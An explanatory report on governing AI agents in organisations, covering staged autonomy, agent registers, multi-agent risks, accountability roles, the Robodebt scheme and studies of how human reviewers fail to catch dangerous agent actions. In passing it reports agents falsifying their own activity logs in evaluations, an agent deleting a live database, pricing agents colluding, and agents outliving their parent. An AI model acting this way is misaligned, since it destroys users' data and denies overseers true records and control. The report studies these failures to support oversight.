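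PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by running the agent where it could not read live credentials. A token restricted to staging would also have been harmless. A narrower token for live domains might still have allowed the deletion, because the scopes Abdelwahab lists restrict tokens by account, workspace, project and environment, not by type of action. A spending cap or rate limit would not have helped, because the deletion took only one command.

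Other limits would have allowed the deletion but contained the damage. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. It has since added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A daily copy with another provider would have reduced the gap in PocketOS's records from three months to at most a day.

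### Widening autonomy in stages

Organisations rarely know at the outset how much freedom an agent can safely have, so many start with little and add more. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first, only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow, and opened connections to approved tools one at a time. GovTech also replaced its early safeguards with simpler ones because the originals required complicated local set-ups that put developers off.

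Dayos, a business-software company, set an AI agent's autonomy by type of task. It scored each kind of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer has to approve. It does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

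Dayos treats every action in the largest group as fully reversible and audits a sample every two weeks. Classing them all as reversible seems too generous. The group includes access requests, and if the agent lets the wrong person into a confidential folder, withdrawing access two weeks later will not retrieve what they copied. Resetting a password for an impostor raises the same problem. Dayos should have asked whether it could undo the consequences of each action as well as the action itself.

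Staged autonomy also needs enough evidence at each stage to justify the next. Suppose clerks check 300 randomly chosen refund decisions and find no errors. As a statistical rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases checked gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the true error rate, in this case about 1 per cent. That might justify raising the refund limit a little. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the clerks would have to check 30,000 decisions without finding an error. Trials are therefore much better at revealing common mistakes than rare disasters, so a long clean record is a weak argument for giving an agent the power to delete a database.

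The calculation also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Larger refunds may attract more determined fraudsters, and a new model may make different mistakes from the old one. IMDA therefore suggests a full review when an organisation updates the model or changes its autonomy. The retailer should return the agent to an earlier stage after an update, even though the agent will then save less time.

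### The agent register

Permissions tend to stay in place after the work they were for has ended, especially when the person who requested them moves on. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews its entry. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited authority in writing and which the giver can revoke.

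| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Refund agent 02, with its own login |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, refunds manager |
| Purpose | Decide and pay refunds of up to £50 for late, missing or faulty goods bought on our website |
| May read | Orders, delivery records, complaints and past refunds |
| May do | Repay the card that paid, up to £50 an order, £100 a customer in any 90 days and £4,000 a day; tell customers the decision; refer complaints to a clerk |
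| Record of actions | Kept by the payment and complaints systems; the agent cannot edit it |
| Start | Tuesday 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | Tuesday 2 March 2027, 10 a.m. |

The short statement of purpose lets a reviewer question each permission. If someone later adds access to customers' browsing history, Marsh has to explain how it relates to refunds. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the monitoring system, never the agent, to record what the agent did, because agents in OpenAI's 2026 evaluations falsified their own activity logs.

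An expiry date stops an abandoned agent that would otherwise keep running until somebody noticed it. At the manufacturer whose parts-ordering agent lost its owner in March, a 90-day limit would have stopped the agent by the end of June unless someone had taken it over. The date has to apply to the agent's credentials, because a date recorded only in a spreadsheet won't stop the agent. Expiry can also halt parts orders for a working factory, so the owner needs a warning well beforehand, and the agent should expire on a weekday morning when staff are present. Managers may also come to renew every entry without reading it.

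A register would probably have many agents to record. The 82 per cent figure that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite for unapproved agents comes from the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 68 per cent of respondents nevertheless expressed high confidence in their view of the agents they had. The survey's term is "previously unknown", which need not mean unapproved, because another department may have approved an agent without telling the security team. A register will miss such agents if it relies on people to report them. The retailer can avoid many of these omissions by refusing to issue credentials to any agent that is not in the register.

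### When agents from several organisations interact

Even careful limits on each agent may not limit what a group of agents does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent without permission to do something asks another agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. For example, an agent that only summarises complaints could get the refund agent to issue a refund. The remedy is to narrow the authority at each handover and check it again before every sensitive action, which adds delay. An agent that starts other agents can also leave them running after it is shut down, so Reid and colleagues recommend time limits and a ceiling on the number of such agents.

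Agents can also pass on mistakes without exceeding any permission. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file named after the list, and the agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list while people told them it did not exist.

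An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can inspect, change or stop any of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from two arrangements in which no single organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, as on a marketplace. Each controls its own agents and depends on the shared rules and infrastructure for the rest. An open environment has no common authority, and an organisation may know nothing about the agent it is dealing with beyond the messages they exchange.

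A retailer can enter an open environment unintentionally. The refund agent's designers may have expected people to write the complaints, but a customer can now have a personal agent write them. Suppose the personal agent claims £45 for a missing parcel from the retailer and another £45 from the courier. Each company's agent checks its own records, finds the claim reasonable and pays. The customer receives £90 for a £45 parcel, although both companies' agents stayed within their limits.

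There is no separate limit on the total loss. If 500 retailers each allow their agents to pay out £4,000 a day, a fraudster with enough agents could take up to £2 million a day from them. Each retailer would see only its own losses, which would be within its daily limit, and none would see the pattern. The harm can also fall on people outside all of these systems. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents that observe one another and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. A price limit at each shop would not prevent this if the higher price was within the limit.

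The parties could share a record of claims or agree on a joint cap, but they would have to trust someone to run it and give up some commercial and customer privacy. Some firms prefer to restrict where agents can act. The drug company MSD, for example, by default confines agents built into its suppliers' software to that software, which prevents them from doing some useful work across systems. The retailer could similarly require proof of loss from the courier's records before paying any claim, though this would slow refunds.

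Much of this has not happened yet. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose, and those that put agents in front of customers mostly kept them to narrow tasks. Reid and colleagues nevertheless identify risks that no existing organisation can control. A retailer can limit its own losses from these risks but has no power to set limits for everyone else.

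## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation

The register names Helen Marsh as the refund agent's owner, but she did not train its model, connect it to the payment system or decide how many clerks the retailer employs. Suppose the model's developer releases an update, and the agent begins refusing valid claims from customers whose parcels the courier left with a neighbour. It refuses 2,000 before anyone notices the pattern. The developer announced the update. The software firm that built the agent offered to run new tests, but the retailer declined to pay for them. The engineers installed what the firm sent them. Marsh was watching the average time to close a complaint, which had fallen, and each clerk saw only a handful of odd refusals.

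People who work on an AI system can have good reasons for disclaiming responsibility for it. Those in charge of one part of the system's life often cannot see or control the other parts, according to *AI RMF Core* (2023). This is the central part of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that is now under revision. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that AI agents act faster than people can intercept them, and that laws written for human decisions fit agents badly.

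Medsker and Virmani also blame the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, but after an accident it can seem to explain what happened, as if the agent had made a choice that no person has to answer for. Yet when an agent deletes a live database, people have set its permissions and approved its deployment. This somewhat weakens their claim that such a failure belongs to everyone and no one. If people make these decisions, an organisation can settle in advance who makes them and keep a record.

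The organisation can start with its suppliers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). One of the standard's controls is to allocate responsibilities among the organisation, its partners, suppliers and customers. The retailer's contract could require ten working days' notice of any update, and Marsh could use that time to rerun the test on 1,000 old complaints. A small customer may not get such a clause from a large developer. Without one, the retailer has to detect updates itself.

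### Who decides and who can overrule

ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and to tell the organisation who holds them. NIST's *Govern*, a companion guide to the framework, lists twelve kinds of role to define, from the board to the people who buy AI systems. Neither document specifies who may overrule whom. The table gives one possible arrangement for the retailer.

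| Role | What it decides | What it needs to know | Whom it can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner (Marsh) | Whether the agent keeps running within its mandate | Error rates, complaints, supplier changes | The agent and the clerks |
| Operating staff (clerks, duty engineer) | Referred claims, and whether to pause the agent | The mandate, the reason for each referral, how to pause | The agent, and the owner for as long as a pause lasts |
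| Independent risk function | Whether the tests justify deployment or a wider role | Test results and incidents, directly from the systems | The owner |
| Internal audit | What to examine and when | Everything, including objections that managers rejected | Nobody; it reports to the board |
| Executives | Whether to widen the agent's role, and what to spend on checking it | Losses, staffing, unresolved objections | The owner and, with written reasons, the risk function |
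| Board | How much risk the retailer accepts | Which decisions its AI systems influence, and audit findings | The executives |

A clerk can pause the agent, but only an executive can widen its role, because an unnecessary pause delays some refunds for a few hours, while an unwise extension of its role can last for months. But useful changes take longer this way, and a busy executive may approve them without reading them.

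Marsh's responsibility should not exceed her power. NIST notes that some organisations give a designated officer authority, staff and a budget. If the finance director refused to pay for new tests after the update, that decision is the finance director's responsibility and should be recorded as such. The clerks need real authority too. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion article by the lawyer Arthur Sidney, argues that government agencies should decide, before deploying a system, which officials can override or suspend it.

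The risk function exists because people who have built something want it to succeed. According to NIST, testers in some organisations work separately from developers and report through the risk function or directly to executives, which helps to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project after spending heavily on it. In what banks and other firms often call "three lines of defence", the people who run a system manage its risks, a risk team checks their work, and internal auditors check both. NIST accepts that this may be impractical for a small organisation. A firm of twelve people could instead ask an employee who did not build the system to test it, provided that managers must respond to the findings.

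Internal auditors check whether the other roles are working. ISO/IEC 42001 requires audits at planned intervals by people chosen for their objectivity and impartiality. Auditors in the table cannot overrule anyone, because an auditor who set the refund limit would later have to audit that choice. Their influence depends on who reads their findings. The standard requires audit results to go to "relevant managers" and into top management's periodic review, so a firm can comply even if its board never sees them. The retailer's auditors therefore report to the board as well.

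Directors and engineers need different information. Erpenbach wants board reports to identify the decisions a system currently influences, whereas many now give its technical specification. The retailer's directors would find the model's name less useful than knowing that the agent refuses one claim in nine and that the website now uses the agent's notes to withhold next-day delivery. Erpenbach adds that directors remain responsible for the result even when the delegation is well documented.

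No single division of responsibility will suit every organisation. In *Designing organizational control mechanisms for consequential AI systems*, Amin, Dobbe and Renes propose a ten-step method for turning the values of the people an AI system affects into duties for particular staff. They tried it in a case study of Japanese life insurance and concluded that the right controls depend heavily on local circumstances. The study tested whether others could repeat the method but did not test whether it reduces harm.

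### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran unlawfully for about four years despite having lawyers, senior officials, ministers and an outside watchdog around it. It was automated arithmetic, far simpler than a modern AI agent, so the failure can't be blamed on an opaque model. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the income the person had reported, the department inferred under-reporting and invited the person to disprove it. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

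A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation would wrongly show A$13,000 of undeclared income during the half-year on benefits. Irregular earnings like these are common among people who claim benefits, and they were the ones who had to produce old payslips.

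Australia's Robodebt scheme charged people more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts between 2015 and 2019, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023). The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports a link between the scheme and a number of suicides.

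In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department told Human Services that the proposed use was unlawful. However, the proposal disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem when it went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March 2015, in a package of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the submission.

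The Cabinet committee could have refused the scheme in 2015 if it had known. Human Services could have stopped the scheme at any time, and paused it in January 2017 after months of public criticism. The department used the pause to improve recipients' experience of the process but left the averaging in place. Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme resumed.

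In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns about lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, but the demands continued. They ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke the law, and the Federal Court issued a ruling late that year. Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), records in a summary of the inquiry that the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero in 2020.

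The Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman decided as they did because they lacked information, but that does not explain the decisions of officials who knew about the legal advice. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's preface, which describes how little interest there was in whether the scheme was legal and how public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. Raising the legal problem again would have threatened those savings.

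The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and several would help a warning reach the person making the decision. New budget proposals would have to state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Departments would have to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, so nobody could leave an unwelcome opinion in draft indefinitely. Managers would have to review and answer feedback from frontline staff.

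The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The commission expected them to prevent a recurrence. They should help against haste and carelessness, but an official willing to deceive colleagues could still leave advice off a form, though the omission would now be easier to prove. The commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. It did not refer either of the two to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

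### The decision record

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations write down each consequential decision before acting on it. The record states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop and undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. For example, if Marsh asks to raise the agent's refund limit from £50 to £150, the organisation would start this record before changing the limit.

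| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Amir Shah, analyst: over eight weeks, clerks agreed with 588 of 600 sampled decisions, or 98 per cent |
| Challenge | Ruth Cole, risk manager: every claim in the sample was for £50 or less, and larger refunds may attract more fraud. She asks for a four-week trial in which a clerk approves each larger claim before payment |
| Decision | Daniel Price, operations director, accepts the challenge on 26 January 2027 and orders the trial |
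| Reversibility | Engineers can restore the £50 limit within minutes, but the retailer may not recover money that has reached a customer |
| Outcome | Clerks overturn 9 of 120 decisions on the larger claims. Price keeps the limit at £50 |

The clerks agreed with the agent on only 92.5 per cent of the larger claims, and the mandate treats anything below 95 per cent as failure. Cole's objection was useful because she made it while Price could still change his mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against logging objections after the decision, when they can no longer affect it. They also say the challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead. If Price had rejected the challenge, his name and reasons would be in the record.

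With a similar record for Robodebt, the Cabinet committee would have seen the 2014 advice, but only if the people who wrote it could enter it themselves. Someone who promotes a project and also summarises the objections to it can leave out the most serious one. The retailer should therefore let Cole write her own entry and prevent Price and Marsh from editing it.

The record also has to cover early choices, because a company may settle whether to release a system before the formal decision, when it chooses which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. Recording every such choice would make the important ones hard to find, so the retailer might record only decisions that widen the agent's role, change its model or reject a safety objection.

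When something goes wrong, Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge whether the decision was reasonable given the information available. Judging people by results alone can distort their behaviour. A surgeon, for example, can keep the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a refunds manager who answers only for fraud losses could reduce them by refusing every doubtful claim.

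### Protecting people who object

A clerk who thinks the agent is refusing valid claims may have to tell the manager who championed it. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a process for reporting concerns, which its guidance says should be open to contractors as well as employees. The guidance also calls for confidential or anonymous reports, qualified staff with powers to investigate, a route to management, a timely response and effective protection from reprisals. A firm that leaves out the whole process has to justify this in writing, but because the guidance is optional, it can keep the process and drop the protection from reprisals without explaining why.

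Rosenbacke and colleagues take their model from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. They would also keep challengers' names out of the public summary of a decision record, so only an independent supervisor would see them. This may not conceal a challenger's identity in a small team. If the retailer has three refund clerks and one has complained about the agent since Christmas, Marsh will know who wrote the report. The retailer would then need to protect that clerk openly, for example by having someone outside Marsh's department approve any change to the clerk's pay, shifts or contract for a year.

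People also keep doubts to themselves when no rule puts them at risk for speaking up. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation, in which a junior officer doubted the captain but did not insist. Airlines later required captains to respond when a co-pilot raised a doubt. A similar rule at the retailer would require Marsh to reply in writing to each concern within, say, five working days. She could still reject a concern, since clerks can be wrong about the agent and some may object because they fear for their jobs.

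### The moral crumple zone

Naming an owner can make accountability worse if the organisation uses that person as a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The operator then protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

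Suppose the retailer cuts its refund clerks from eight to three over Marsh's objection, and the agent's mistakes then go unnoticed for a month. Because Marsh is the accountable owner, the retailer could dismiss her and announce that it had dealt with the problem. The three remaining clerks also risk being blamed, though on a smaller scale. Medsker and Virmani argue that autonomous systems often appear reliable because junior or temporary workers correct their mistakes, and that organisations then expose these workers to liability.

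Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that recording a name should keep a committee structure from obscuring who made a decision, without making that person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. Their record would help Marsh because it would contain her objection and the name of the executive who overrode it. They concede that some complex failures cannot be traced to one decision, and that people who face too much personal blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend. A cautious owner, for example, might send every claim to a clerk and leave the customers waiting.

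Before naming an owner, the retailer can check whether the candidate is able to stop the agent, read its logs and get money for tests. If not, the register should name someone more senior. The six people referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission over Robodebt included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The commission found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It took a royal commission to refer someone that senior, and a company investigating itself has more reason to end its inquiry at the refunds manager.

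### Structures detached from practice

An organisation can have all these roles and still make its decisions without the people who hold them. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures because they look legitimate, and may then detach them from the work. For example, the retailer's AI committee might meet every quarter to approve changes that engineers made weeks before.

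The clause on roles in ISO/IEC 42001 singles out only two duties, keeping the management system in line with the standard and reporting on its performance to top management. A firm could assign both to conscientious people and still have nobody able to halt the refund agent. NIST addresses this gap more directly by suggesting, among other things, that organisations document whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to modify, limit or stop the use of the AI.

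Rosenbacke and colleagues require any answer about who is in control to include a name, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested, to distinguish a working arrangement from a description of one. "Our AI committee oversees all automated systems" includes none of these. The retailer could answer that Helen Marsh has owned the agent since 1 December 2026, that managers have recorded 14 decisions about it, and that staff challenged five and changed two. It could add that a clerk paused the agent on 12 January in a test watched by an outside auditor, and that payments stopped within four minutes. If nobody had tried to stop the agent, Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer that plainly said so.

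An outsider can check each part of such an answer, so it is harder to invent than a policy. Managers who want to show that they listen could still inflate the numbers by recording trivial objections and accepting them all, so an auditor has to read a sample of the entries. A high number of stops does not prove good control either, because it may mean that staff are vigilant or that the agent is badly designed. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

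The fifty older practices, from double-entry bookkeeping to rocket launches that any one controller can halt, are illustrations, not proof. Robodebt is better evidence of how responsibility fails than of what would have prevented the failure. It gives some support for testing both who can stop a system and what that person knows. The Department of Human Services would have passed a test of its power to stop the scheme, because it paused it in January 2017, but it then restarted the scheme with the unlawful calculation unchanged.

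## Human review and its capacity

Marsh's clerks can overturn any of the refund agent's decisions, but only if they notice that something is wrong. Suppose the agent proposes to refuse a claim because the courier recorded a delivery. A clerk will probably agree after reading only the agent's note, but may pay the claim after opening the courier's record and finding that a neighbour took the parcel. The log shows a completed review in both cases.

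Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and it can affect a clerk from the first claim of the day. Approval fatigue develops with repetition, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

### Four forms of review

An organisation can have people review an AI agent's work in several ways, and reviewers need different things for each. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, review its plan before it starts, watch it work with the power to intervene, or audit a sample of its finished work.

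| Form of review | Information | Competence | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The exact action, the records behind it, and whether anyone can undo it | Enough knowledge to decide the claim without the agent | A few minutes per action, while the customer waits | To refuse without asking a manager |
| Watching and intervening | A live view of the agent's actions | Familiarity with its normal behaviour and usual faults | Unbroken attention, and actions slow enough to interrupt | To pause the agent at once |
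| Reviewing a plan | The steps, the data and what happens if a step fails | The ability to see what the plan leaves out | One longer session before work begins | To change or reject the plan |
| Auditing a sample | Complete records, including refusals and cases nobody referred | The ability to decide cases afresh and spot a pattern | Hours set aside every week | To reopen decisions and have the agent's limits changed |

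A clerk who has everything listed in one of these rows could still review badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier research. Overseers need the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to recognise a risk. They must also be fit to work and motivated to do the job properly. A retailer that pays its clerks for each claim they close gives them a reason to approve quickly.

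An approval gate is the only one of these forms of review that requires a person to approve every irreversible action, and it takes the most work from reviewers. Watching the agent takes less work, but it only helps if the agent is slow enough for a person to interrupt. Nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. A reviewer can read a plan once and influence hundreds of later actions, if the agent follows the plan.

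Audits come too late to help the customers whose claims are sampled, but they can reveal a pattern that no single clerk would see. Whether they do depends heavily on how the sample is chosen. Suppose the agent decides 630 claims in a week and refuses 70, of which 14 are valid claims for parcels left with neighbours. A random sample of 30 from all 630 claims will include, on average, fewer than one of those 14, while a random sample of 30 from the refusals will include about six.

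*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its finished code, but they rarely watched it work. They tended to give agents small tasks, which ended quickly and made watching seem unnecessary. That habit may not last as agents take on longer tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

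These developers also took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed the output for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent, and one had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work. That is fair to the developers, but an organisation that counts their approvals as a safeguard needs to know how they reviewed the code.

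### How many reviewers

A manager can estimate the staff needed for an approval gate with a short formula:

reviewers needed = actions per hour × share referred × minutes per review ÷ usable minutes per reviewer-hour

Suppose the retailer grows until its agents for refunds, deliveries and product listings together take 2,000 actions an hour. Software refers 5 per cent of these to a person, and a proper review takes three minutes. After breaks, handovers and writing up decisions, each reviewer has 36 minutes an hour left for reviews. The retailer needs 2,000 × 0.05 × 3 ÷ 36 = 8.3 reviewers, so it must have nine on duty. If it wanted a person to approve every action, it would need 167.

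Agents can work all night, and keeping nine people on duty around the clock takes 1,512 hours of work a week. If each person worked 35 hours, the retailer would have to employ 44 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. It could instead hold referred actions until morning, which would be acceptable for a refund but not for a report of an electric shock.

The formula also uses averages. On the Monday after a courier strike, the agents might refer 200 cases an hour instead of 100. Nine reviewers would still have only 324 usable minutes in that hour, or about 97 seconds a case. The reviewers can let a queue build up or work faster. If they work faster, a manager who monitors only the length of the queue will see no problem.

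The formula also cannot predict how many errors the reviewers will catch. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions each hour are dangerous. The software refers 16 of them, and reviewers with three minutes for each case stop 12. Eight get through, including four that the reviewers saw and approved. To catch more of the four that were never referred, the retailer doubles the referral rate to 10 per cent without hiring more reviewers, and 18 dangerous actions now reach them. If the hurried reviewers stop only half of these, 11 dangerous actions get through, three more than before the retailer expanded human review.

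### A simulation of tired reviewers

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled each one as safe, as needing approval or as forbidden, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Software gave each action a risk score and referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets worse with each further review:

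reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action until the 25th review. The chance of catching one then falls to 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th, and remains at 20% after that.

Turan then varied the threshold. At a capacity of 25, the best result came from referring 64 per cent of actions, which let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. When the software referred every action to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. Doubling the capacity to 50 raised the best referral rate to 72 per cent. At that rate, 22 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 per cent when the software referred everything.

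This is a simulation, and Turan assumed its fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that curve. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. A retailer should not adopt 64 per cent as a target, but it can copy the method by measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch at different workloads and setting the referral rate accordingly.

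To do that, managers first have to agree on what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more closely, particularly if their mandate includes figures. However, if two clerks disagree about whether a claim is suspicious, a manager can't tell from their approvals alone which one has stopped paying attention.

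### What people catch at the gate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment and approved or refused its permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed.

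The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits Turan's assumption that reliability falls with load but contradicts the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Rest breaks alone might have raised the refusal rate back to 17 per cent.

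Employees may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer might look harder at a command that could delete their own company's database. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check the default, which it says lets customers produce more work. It does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

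Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

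In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a failure in itself. The difference still suggests that people engage more with a plan than with its individual steps, although they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. A reviewer has more reason to ask which accounts are affected and why when shown a plan to "tidy up old customer accounts" than when shown the fortieth request to edit a file.

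### From approving to interrupting

Users supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work, and that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

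This reading is plausible, but the number of interruptions is a poor measure of safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. These figures do not show whether users intervened before or after harmful actions.

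Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step impractical, and the work is also harder to check. Anthropic used its own model to classify these actions and could not see any review that took place outside the logs, so the true figures may be higher.

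### Mistakes that pass the tests

Anyone who reads a deletion command carefully can see that it looks dangerous, but many errors are less obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automated checks fail in two others, and contained an error that passed the checks in the remaining two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

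One hidden error would have been relevant to the retailer. The code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden errors (27.8 per cent) in the first round. They then saw their results, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4 per cent). They checked the code about as often as before, but their checks were better aimed at what could go wrong. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

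The participants who missed errors were seldom obviously careless. In 65 of the 71 tasks with hidden errors, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 tasks they relied on general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code, and in five they produced evidence of the error but misread it. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed an error, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

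Skill in the underlying work helped more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, though both groups were small. People who often used agents did no better than people who seldom did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that longer reviews catch more errors.

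Seeing a failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This finding is tentative because those 11 results came from six people. The experiment used short tasks with little at stake, and success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many errors a refund clerk would miss.

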